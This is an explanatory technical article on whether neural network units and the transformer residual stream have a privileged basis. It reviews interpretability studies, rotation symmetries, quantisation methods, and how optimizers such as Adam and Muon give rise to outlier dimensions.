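Under the symmetry test, a ReLU layer allows only reorderings and positive rescalings of its units. A layer that uses tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, allows only reorderings and sign flips. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can flip the sign of a unit before tanh and flip it back afterwards without changing the result. Rescaling doesn't work because the curve levels off, so tripling a unit before tanh and dividing by three afterwards generally gives a different result.

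Rotation affects a tanh layer more when the activations are larger. For z = (2, −2), tanh gives (0.96, −0.96). If we rotate z by 45 degrees to (2.83, 0), apply tanh and rotate back, we get (0.70, −0.70). For z = (0.1, −0.1), the two results differ by only 0.3 per cent, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. A tanh layer with small activations therefore hardly has a privileged basis in practice. ReLU has its corner at zero, so the rotation changes its output by the same proportion for (0.1, −0.1) as for (1, −1).

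Many recent language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use gated units:

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x),

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two vectors. The second branch, W_up x, is linear, so one might think that its axes are arbitrary. But the multiplication pairs each entry with one particular partner. Suppose the two branches hold (1, 0) and (0, 1), and ignore SiLU for the moment. Their product is (0, 0). If we rotate both by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), with the product (−0.5, 0.5), and rotating back gives (0, 0.71). So the multiplication alone is enough to privilege the axes. We can still multiply a unit's linear branch by −1 and correct for it in the next weights, which means that the sign of a gated unit is arbitrary even though its axis is not.

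The table compares these units with a neuron described by its firing rate.

| | Neuron | ReLU unit | tanh unit | Gated unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent below a threshold | Yes | Yes | No | Nearly |
| Can be negative | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has a maximum | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| State depends on recent inputs | Yes | No | No | No |

ReLU units come closest to biological neurons, but they don't exist separately in the way cells do. If we replace one unit with two identical copies and halve their outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. That function therefore doesn't determine how many units the network has, whereas an anatomist can count the neurons in a piece of tissue. A unit also incurs no penalty for being active unless the designer adds one.

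A convolutional layer in an image network applies each set of weights at every position in the image, and researchers usually count all the units that share a set as one unit, called a channel. A neuron in visual cortex responds only to its own part of the visual field, so a channel is more like a sheet of similar neurons than a single cell.

### Random directions that look meaningful

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions, which are random mixtures of units, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a classifier of handwritten digits and AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. The images that most activated a given unit usually shared some visible property, but the images that most activated a random direction had just as much in common. They concluded that the meaning in the higher layers is in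 the space of activations as a whole, not in individual units.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues replaced the viewer's judgement with a pixel count. They assembled images in which people had labelled the pixels with almost 1,200 concepts, such as objects, parts, materials and colours. For each channel, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent. They then divided the area shared by the marked places and a concept by the total area covered by either, and treated the channel as a detector if the result was above 0.04. This standard is lenient, because a marked area and a concept of equal size need to share only about 8 per cent of their pixels.

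Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 channels of a late layer of AlexNet, which they had trained to recognise scenes. After a full random rotation, individual channels detected about 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts. The rotated layer held the same information, so the loss must come from the choice of axes. They will have missed detectors for concepts outside their fixed list, but this applies to the rotated layer too.

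Both results can be right, because the two tests measure different parts of a unit's response. Suppose a layer has 100 units, each of which responds equally strongly to every picture of its own kind of object and not at all to anything else, and there are 10,000 pictures, 100 of each kind. A random direction gives each unit a random weight, so its nine highest-scoring pictures all show the kind of object whose unit got the largest weight. Somebody who sees only those nine pictures will think the direction detects only that kind of object. But its 500 highest-scoring pictures show five unrelated kinds, whereas a single unit responds only to the 100 pictures of one kind.

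Real layers are much messier than this example, but it shows why a few top images are weak evidence about an axis. Szegedy and colleagues showed that random directions can also look meaningful when judged by their top images. Bau and colleagues' measure uses more of the response and compares it with labels chosen in advance, so it is a better test of whether native axes align with content more than rotated ones do.

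### Ablating selective units

A unit that responds to something nameable may still contribute little to the network's decisions. Ari Morcos, David Barrett and colleagues (2018) investigated this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured how far a unit prefers one class of image by

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its mean for all the others. A unit that averages 10 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.67. They then ablated units (held their activation at a fixed value) and recorded the loss in accuracy. Highly selective units turned out to be no more important than units with no clear preference.

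Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied the same year that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of the loss of overall accuracy when it is ablated, but found that ablating one unit can significantly reduce accuracy on particular classes, and that selectivity helps predict these losses. Both findings are unsurprising, because with 1,000 equally common classes, a unit that is essential for recognising one class and irrelevant to the rest can't lower overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed 20 of the 512 channels in a late layer of a scene classifier, and its ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes dropped close to chance.

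Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed the class selectivity of units by adding a term to the training objective that discouraged or encouraged it. In one network, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and in another a reduction improved accuracy by about two percentage points. Accuracy fell quickly and severely when they raised selectivity above its natural level. These networks therefore don't need units that each prefer one class, but they may still need units that respond to something nameable, because a class is only one kind of content. For example, a unit that responds to wheels has low class selectivity because it is active for cars, buses and bicycles, but it is easy to describe.

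As the previous section explained, removing some axis will change the output in any basis, so none of these ablations shows on its own that the native axes are special. The ablations do show that a unit's usefulness depends on which outputs one measures, much as a small brain lesion might go unnoticed in a general test of vision.

### Changing what singles out the axes

In an ordinary network, the nonlinearity acts along the native axes, and often the optimiser does too. If activations line up with those axes, it is hard to tell whether the nonlinearity or the optimiser is responsible. Bird separated the two in the small autoencoders described earlier. He chose the directions along which the activation functions acted, and trained with plain momentum gradient descent, which treats all directions alike.

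For every pair of chosen directions, Bird rotated a cone with a half-angle of about 26 degrees through the plane they define, and recorded the share of activation vectors that fell inside it at each angle. One of the networks, trained on handwritten digits, had 24 units and 48 chosen directions, with tanh acting along each. The vectors clustered around the chosen directions. Bird measured them before any activation function had acted on them, so the bounds on tanh's output can't have pushed them there. They clustered because training had changed the weights that feed the layer.

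That is good evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, but weaker evidence that different axes carry different content. Some cones held around 90 per cent of the data, and since the ten digits are about equally common, those cones must include images of nearly every digit. Bird accepts that alignment across a whole dataset only suggests a code with one meaning per axis, but he found some examples of such a code when he analysed meaningful subsets of the images separately.

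Timo Flesch, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2022) varied the scale of the initial weights while keeping the nonlinearity the same. They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on two tasks. The stimuli varied along two dimensions, and a context cue indicated which one mattered. Many hidden units came to specialise in one task when the initial weights were small, but they kept responding to mixtures of the stimulus dimensions and context when the initial weights were large.

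The reason lies in how the weights grow. In a network with the output

f(x) = Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x),

the training signal for the incoming weights wᵢ is proportional to the outgoing weight aᵢ, and the signal for aᵢ is proportional to the unit's activation. Each therefore grows at a rate set by the other, roughly exponentially at first. Suppose two units start at a strength of 0.001 and the second grows at half the rate of the first. When the first reaches 1, the second has only reached about 0.03, so the units that started in a useful direction take over. If both start at 0.5, the second has reached 0.71 by the time the first gets to 1, and the network's random starting mixture largely survives. When the initial weights are larger still, the network can fit the tasks by changing each unit very little.

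ReLU can then turn a unit off completely in a context where it isn't needed. Suppose the stimulus contributes anything from −1 to 1 to a unit's input, and the cue adds 1 in the first task and −1 in the second. The total lies between 0 and 2 in the first task and between −2 and 0 in the second, where ReLU sets it to zero, so the unit can't affect the second task. If we rotated the axes of this unit and a unit active only in the second task by 45 degrees, both new coordinates would be active in both tasks.

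The same ReLU layer can end up with mixed or specialised units depending on the scale of its initial weights, even though random weights from a normal distribution favour no axis at any scale. The nonlinearity makes specialisation along the native axes useful but does not guarantee it.

Flesch and colleagues also scanned the brains of people who had learned a similar pair of tasks. Activity in frontal and parietal cortex resembled that of the networks with small initial weights, in that the two tasks occupied perpendicular planes. This is a resemblance in population geometry, which rotation doesn't change. Each point in a scan also averages over a very large number of cells, so we can't tell from the scans whether individual neurons specialised.

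### Circuits through MLP neurons

A transformer language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on one token at a time. The MLP expands the incoming vector into a larger hidden layer, applies an elementwise or gated nonlinearity, and maps the result back to the original size. The hidden units just after the nonlinearity are called MLP neurons. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of them in each layer.

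For several years, most researchers thought MLP neurons were too hard to interpret and worked with learned features instead. They often found these with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a long list. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra network was necessary. They looked for *circuits*, which are small sets of components that account for a behaviour, in a grammatical task. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is".

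They scored each component's influence on this preference using 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring components as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activation. A circuit is *faithful* if the preference remains. It is *complete* if the preference disappears when only the circuit's components are set to their averages. On sentences held back for testing, a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete, and did as well as one with the same number of SAE features.

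Earlier comparisons used the output of the feed-forward block, after the last linear map, and circuits there needed about 100 times as many coordinates as circuits made of MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinearity privileges the axes of the hidden layer, where the neurons are, but not those of the output. This is plausible, but the hidden layer also has 3.5 times as many coordinates as the output. Comparing the hidden layer with random rotations of itself would isolate the effect of the axes.

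Arora and colleagues also changed how they scored influence. A common method averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs, and by this method MLP neurons still looked somewhat worse than SAE features. They used RelP instead, which freezes each nonlinearity at its current setting and treats the model as linear around that input. Some of the apparent disadvantage of MLP neurons therefore came from the scoring method.

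Changing the basis leaves the total effect on a linear readout the same but changes how many components produce it. If 200 units supply nearly all of the effect, a random rotation will spread it over thousands of coordinates. A small circuit in the unit basis is therefore a sign that this basis is privileged.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential MLP neurons and hand-picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. They could also make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 such questions by varying a single MLP neuron. More than 200 of the influential MLP neurons still have no clear role,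 and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran ten million pieces of text through Llama 3.1 8B without choosing a task first. They noted which MLP neurons influenced each prediction and grouped those that were often influential together. One group contains six neurons in six different layers, and after "an" it promotes words that start with a vowel. They measured its effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model's predicted probabilities stay the same and increases as they change. Removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them, along with four that matter to a large share of all text, and zeroing the other 86,006 MLP neurons in those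 layers gave only 0.053.

Ablating units one at a time can also mislead. When Shilov and colleagues kept only the strongest of the group's six units, the average divergence was 0.68, compared with 4.56 when they kept none. But removing any one of the six from the full group made almost no difference, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. In a group that copies words from earlier in the text, by contrast, removing one MLP neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

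Such groups account for only part of what the model does. On 10.3 per cent of new texts, a group of up to 128 MLP neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. The share fell to 3.3 per cent when one group had to explain at least twelve layers. Shilov and colleagues note that their method may miss some groups. They compare sets of MLP neurons only with each other, not with sets of rotated axes, so the figures are better evidence of how the model uses its neurons than of whether other axes would work as well.

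### The argument over superposition

Even in a layer with privileged axes, a unit need not match any one feature if the network packs unrelated features into the same units, as the theory of superposition proposes. For example, one unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google developed in 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026, argues that the field misread this example and similar ones. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the unit famous.

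He now thinks that the unit responds to V shapes. It also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and round shapes inhibit it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay two weeks later to make clear that the unit still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. He calls the general pattern *recursive generalisation*, in which a unit starts with one function and acquires related ones. One unit in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

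Cammarata attributes much of what remains confusing about InceptionV1 to its architecture. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent are easy to interpret in a network with the same size and training data but later improvements to the design. InceptionV1 already used ReLU, so if this is right, whether a unit represents something we can name depends on much more than the nonlinearity.

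Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit. *I Can See Everything*, a blog post by thezvi about the essay, quotes his figures for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of an MLP neuron separately and calls each a pole, which makes sense for gated units. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives his estimate as about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 MLP neurons. In 2023, he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent in the same model.

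As thezvi warns, going from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like improvement, because the models and the criteria for success differ. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a unit with a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. This seems to be the central issue. A description such as "V shapes" is useful if it predicts which new images will activate the unit, and Cammarata's does so with some success. A chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" explains how the responses came to share a unit, but someone who knew only the first link could not have predicted the last.

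Here too, anybody who looks hard enough may find a common theme in the top examples of a random mixture, as Szegedy and colleagues did. To show that the native axes are special, an audit must therefore show that the same effort spent on random directions gives worse results. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) include random directions as a baseline and conclude that MLP neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

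De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, point out that a polysemantic unit, which responds to several things, can still be more selective for particular content than a random mixture of units. So even if Cammarata is wrong about how many things a typical unit responds to, the native axes could still be much better than arbitrary ones.

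Some of the disagreement also comes from looking only at what activates a unit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each MLP neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about John, the author of a Gospel. The topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, MLP neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

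Even if each MLP neuron is easy to describe, a prediction may involve many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many MLP neurons each of 23 models had to keep per token to stay within a small, fixed loss of accuracy. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. The largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has far more neurons in total.

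## The transformer residual stream

An MLP neuron affects the rest of a language model by adding to the residual stream, the running vector that every block reads and writes. In most trained language models, a few of the stream's coordinates are far larger than the rest. The symmetry test implies that the stream's native axes are no more special than any others, because each block multiplies the stream by a matrix before applying its nonlinearity, so no elementwise nonlinearity acts on the stream itself. Most of the evidence since 2023 points to the training algorithm as the main cause of the large coordinates.

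### Rotating the stream

A transformer keeps one stream vector x for each token. The vector starts as a column of the embedding matrix E. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, each block changes it to

x + W_out φ(W_in x),

where W_in reads the stream, φ stands for whatever the block does internally, and W_out writes the result. An attention block fits the same pattern, with three reading matrices and a φ that combines information across tokens. After the last block, an output matrix W_U turns x into one score, or logit, for each token that might come next.

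The stream can be rotated by any rotation R without changing the model's outputs, provided that every matrix that touches the stream changes to match. E becomes RE, each W_in becomes W_in Rᵀ, each W_out becomes R W_out, and W_U becomes W_U Rᵀ. The stream then starts as Rx instead of x, and the first block computes W_in RᵀRx, which equals W_in x because RᵀR is the identity. Its nonlinearity receives the same numbers as before, and the block adds R times its old output, so the stream is still R times what it was in the original model. The same holds for every later block, and W_U Rᵀ undoes the rotation at the end, so the logits are identical for every input.

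If an MLP neuron reads the vector (3, 4) from the residual stream with weights (1, 2), its weighted input is 11. Rotating both the vector and the weights clockwise by 45 degrees gives (4.95, 0.71) and (2.12, 0.71), and the weighted input is still 11. The rotation changes the tuning of both stream coordinates but not the tuning of the MLP neuron.

### What normalisation allows

Before each block reads the stream, the model normalises a copy of it. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides x by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain g:

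RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d).

The denominator depends only on the length of x, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. The gains do not commute with every rotation unless they are all equal. But the block multiplies the result by W_in next, and scaling coordinate i by gᵢ has the same effect as scaling column i of W_in by gᵢ, so we can fold the gains into W_in, set them all to 1, and rotate freely. An invertible matrix that changed lengths unevenly would alter the denominator, so normalisation limits the symmetry to rotations and reflections.

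The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This removes whatever part of x lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so it singles out that direction. With 1,280 coordinates, the direction lies 88.4 degrees from every native axis and favours none of them. Any rotation that keeps it fixed commutes with the subtraction, which leaves 1,279 dimensions in which to rotate. We can even remove this exception by subtracting the mean from everything that E and the W_out matrices write. The stream then always has a mean of zero, and LayerNorm does the same as RMSNorm. (LayerNorm's gains fold into W_in, and its added constants fold into the next constant term.)

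Some models, such as Google's Gemma 2, also normalise each block's output and scale it by separate gains before adding it to the stream. Rotating the stream in these models requires an extra matrix after those gains, but the model still computes the same function.

### How engineers use the rotation

Engineers compress models by storing each number in 4 bits, which allows 16 levels. Suppose 127 coordinates lie between −1 and 1 and one coordinate is 30. Sixteen evenly spaced levels from −1 to 30 are about 2.1 apart, so the 127 smaller coordinates all round to one of the two lowest levels. A suitable rotation spreads the 30 over all 128 coordinates, adding or subtracting about 2.7 in each, and the levels can then be roughly 0.5 apart.

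QuaRot applies a fixed rotation of this kind, and SpinQuant learns one. *PrismQuant* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates a rotation suited to how the 4-bit format groups coordinates, and folds it into the embedding, the output matrix and every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The compressed Llama 3.1 70B came within 0.22 percentage points of the original's average accuracy. Because the stream's rotation is folded into the weights, it adds no computation when the model runs. Part of the rotation applied to the MLP neurons, just after the nonlinearity, cannot be folded in and has to be computed for every token.

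SliceGPT, a method from 2024, rotates the stream so that the directions with the least activity fall on a few coordinates, which it then deletes. Only the deletion changes the model's output. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, removed 30 per cent of the dimensions from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, rose from 11.8 to 57.2 with SliceGPT. It rose only to 30.1 when they also took into account how sensitive the output was to each direction, since a direction with little activity can still matter to the blocks that read it.

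### Outlier dimensions

In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues reported that certain coordinates of the stream in large transformers, now called *outlier dimensions*, take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these large values are concentrated in individual coordinates. If the model's axes were arbitrary, a large feature would point in a random direction and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates. With 1,280 coordinates, that is about 3 per cent, so a feature large enough to push one typical coordinate to an outlier value would change all the others by similar amounts.

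In a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions, a typical layer had 20 to 60 dimensions that produced at least one outlier over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The number grew from earlier to later layers. Following Dettmers, an outlier was any value above 6 or below −6.

They also wanted a measure with no arbitrary threshold, and chose *kurtosis*. For one token's stream vector, with mean coordinate μ, it is

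kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − μ)²)²,

where both averages run over the coordinates. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. To draw a random direction in a space with many dimensions, one can draw each coordinate from the same bell curve and rescale the result. If every feature points in such a direction, the stream vector is a sum of these draws, and its coordinates also follow a bell curve. The expected kurtosis is therefore 3 when no basis is privileged.

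A single large coordinate raises the kurtosis sharply. If 1,279 coordinates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the last one is 20, the kurtosis is about 75. Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis of many tokens' vectors and found values far above 3 across the layers. When they randomly rotated the same vectors, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

Elhage and colleagues point out that a kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features that each had their own axis could happen to have bell-shaped activations. A kurtosis well below 3 would also be a sign of a privileged basis. For example, if half the coordinates were 1 and half were −1, the kurtosis would be 1, and a random rotation would raise it to about 3.

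### Ruling out the architecture and the arithmetic

LayerNorm was the only operation in the model's forward pass that obviously depended on the basis. Elhage and colleagues trained a model without its mean subtraction and with a single gain for all coordinates. This model performed as well as the original, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

Another possible cause was rounding. A computer loses digits when it adds a small number to a large one, so a model might do better by keeping large features in their own coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues folded a random rotation into the weights of the finished model with the changed normalisation, as in the derivation above. The loss rose on average, but the change was tiny compared with the model's loss of about 3.02 and much smaller than the difference between training runs with different random seeds. The finished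 model therefore didn't rely on its native axes, even with rounding.

Rounding might still have mattered during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, every block applied the same rotation when it read the stream and reversed it when it wrote. The stream and the weights then had different axes, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights along the weights' own axes. In the second, every read and every write used a different rotation, so no two weight matrices shared axes.

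Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, and both had a stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But in the model with a shared rotation, Elhage and colleagues found the heavy tails again when they looked at the activations along the axes of the weights. In the model with independent rotations, they found only small tails along those axes, mostly in the early layers. The outliers appear along the axes in which the weights are learned, and become large only if many layers share those axes.

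This is strong evidence that rounding in the stream is not the cause. It also shows that a transformer can learn just as well without a privileged basis in its stream, at least at this size.

### Why suspicion fell on Adam

Adam is the algorithm that most developers use to adjust a language model's weights. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

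−η m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. On the first step, this moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient.

Suppose two weights have gradients of 10 and 1. Apart from its sign, Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (6.36, 7.78), and Adam again takes a step proportional to (1, 1). In the original axes, that step is (1.41, 0), so rotating the axes changed the direction in which Adam moves. Plain gradient descent moves along (10, 1) in the original axes in both cases.

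*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) defines a *rotation-equivariant* optimizer as one whose training path rotates when we rotate the parameters, and proves that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has this property. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) applies the idea to the residual stream. If two transformers differ only by a rotation of the stream and train on the same data in the same order, their outputs stay identical at every step under SGD but not under Adam.

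Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was the cause because it was the strongest basis-dependent operation left after these experiments. This explanation also fits the results with built-in rotations, since Adam works in the axes of the weights. But they did not train a model with a different optimizer, and they acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism might also be involved.

### Training with other optimizers

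In 2024, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained a transformer with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. They reported that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which limited the experiment to a small model. Caples and Neuhaus regard the result as conclusive. It shows that changing the optimizer removed the outliers in this model, but SGD differs from Adam in more than its treatment of the axes, so other differences could explain the result.

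In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of the axes. They built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's formula, and rotates the step back. They also replaced the softmax in attention, which makes each head distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can attend to. If none of those tokens is relevant, the head tends to put the weight on the first one. Their replacement, *softmax-1*, adds 1 to the denominator, which allows a head to give almost no weight to any token. The table gives the kurtosis they measured in versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters.

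| Optimizer | Normalisation | Attention | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, separate gains | softmax-1 | 230.4 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, one gain | softmax-1 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp (Adam without the average m) | RMSNorm, one gain | softmax-1 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, one gain | softmax-1 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | RMSNorm, one gain | softmax-1 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain | softmax-1 | 3.0 |
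| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain | ordinary | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, separate gains | softmax-1 | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 188.4 |

Undertraining doesn't explain the low kurtosis with SGD. Kaul and colleagues trained those models eight times as long, and the SGD model with momentum reached a lower perplexity than the Adam model. OrthoAdam produced no outliers and nearly matched Adam's perplexity (26.8 against 26.6). At 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together lowered the kurtosis from 352 to 3.0 for tokens after the first, with no loss of performance.

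The last three rows show that Adam's use of the native axes is only part of the explanation. We can fold the separate gains into the weights of a finished model, but during training the effective weight on a coordinate is the product of a gain and an entry of W_in. As with the incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU unit, a coordinate whose effective weight becomes larger than the others tends to stay larger, and this can happen with any optimizer. So gains can privilege the axes during training even when they have no effect on the symmetry of the function.

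The result with ordinary attention is harder to explain. Attention weights depend on queries and keys, which a rotation of the stream leaves unchanged, so ordinary attention cannot favour one coordinate over another. It can lead the model to produce a very large vector, but something else has to align that vector with a native axis, and the experiments do not show what. In a Llama 2 model of the same size, OrthoAdam without softmax-1 hardly changed the kurtosis (169.5 against 170.0 for tokens after the first).

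*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that two less drastic changes to Adam, a lower learning rate and a larger ε, also reduced the growth of outliers in a model with 130 million parameters. The effect of ε makes sense because when ε is much larger than √v, Adam divides every gradient by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent with momentum.

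### Muon and other matrix optimizers

SGD is too slow for large language models, but there are now faster alternatives that don't treat each weight separately. The best known is Muon, which developers used to train Moonlight and Kimi K2. Muon treats the running average M of a matrix's gradient as a whole. M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ holds the strengths. Muon sets all the strengths to 1 and uses UVᵀ as its step. If we rotate the stream by R, the average for a reading matrix becomes MRᵀ and Muon's step becomes UVᵀRᵀ, which is the old step rotated in the same way.

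Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, sorts nine optimizers by this kind of symmetry. With gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one shared step size, rotating the gradients rotates the updates in the same way. This does not hold for Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion or Adafactor. Singh proves that no fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry of the gradient has this property for all rotations. Adam has it only for reordering coordinates and flipping their signs, the same changes that a tanh layer allows.

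Singh also tested transformers, in which the queries and keys of an attention head can be rotated together without changing any attention weight. Two copies of a model that differed only by such a rotation diverged from the first step when trained with Adam. By the end of training, the products of their query and key weights differed by 56 per cent. With gradient descent or the shared-step Adam, the copies remained indistinguishable. Singh did not test the shared-step Adam on the outliers in the residual stream. It would be a good control there, because it keeps Adam's momentum and step-size adjustment but has no preferred axes.

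*MuonIO* (2026) and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explain that standard versions of Muon leave the embedding matrix to another optimizer, typically Adam. The embedding writes the first values into the stream, so Adam can still distinguish the axes there. This may partly explain why Muon alone did not sufficiently reduce outliers in models with 1.4 billion parameters, as the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports.

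In 2025, Jungwoo Park and colleagues combined Muon with a single gain in each normalisation and a learned matrix after the embedding that spreads large values over many coordinates. They used all three to train a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The excess kurtosis of its activations was 0.04, compared with about 1,819 in a standard model. This is the strongest evidence so far that outlier dimensions are avoidable at a realistic scale, but it doesn't show how much Muon contributed, because they made all three changes at once.

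*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compares activations directly, using the ratio of the sum of the absolute values of a vector's d coordinates to √d times the vector's length. This ratio is about 0.8 for a random direction and close to zero for a vector along one native axis. The ratio was much lower in models trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, than in models trained with Muon. The optimizer seems to matter less once the axes have formed. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), Muon gave lower kurtosis than Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher kurtosis on two, and effectively the same kurtosis on the other two.

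*ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) uses the residual stream's rotational symmetry as a starting point for designing optimizers. It shows that Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, amount to running an Adam-like rule in axes calculated from the gradient. Those axes rotate with the stream, whereas Adam's stay fixed. The paper's own optimizer, which also covers the embedding and output matrices, reached the same loss as AdamW about 1.3 times as fast in models with up to 8 billion active parameters.

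*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that a version of GPT-2 learned significantly worse when Adam worked in rotated axes instead of the native ones. The rotation mixed all 125 million parameters, including ones from different layers. Elhage and colleagues rotated only the stream, and Kaul and colleagues did not mix parameters from different weight matrices. Neither group found worse training. Adam probably benefits from using different step sizes for different parts of the model, which doesn't require distinguishing between the stream's coordinates.

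### What the outliers do

An outlier dimension does not necessarily represent anything about the text. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates are outliers regardless of the input, and suggested that they are a by-product of the optimizer with no meaningful content. A coordinate whose value hardly changes from one input to the next has almost no tuning, even if that value is large.

But such a coordinate can still have a function. The largest values, called *massive activations*, occur mainly at a single token, often the first. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they act as a constant bias on attention, and removing them can make a model worse. Research cited in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found that outlier dimensions in the last layer can help a model predict common tokens.

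Massive activations also seem to reappear when designers try to prevent them. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models with 160 and 290 million parameters produced their answers from a separate, protected channel. The outlier appeared in that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier larger. This suggests that one very large, stable value is useful to a model. The symmetry argument still applies to where that value appears, because a large vector in any direction could serve the same purpose.

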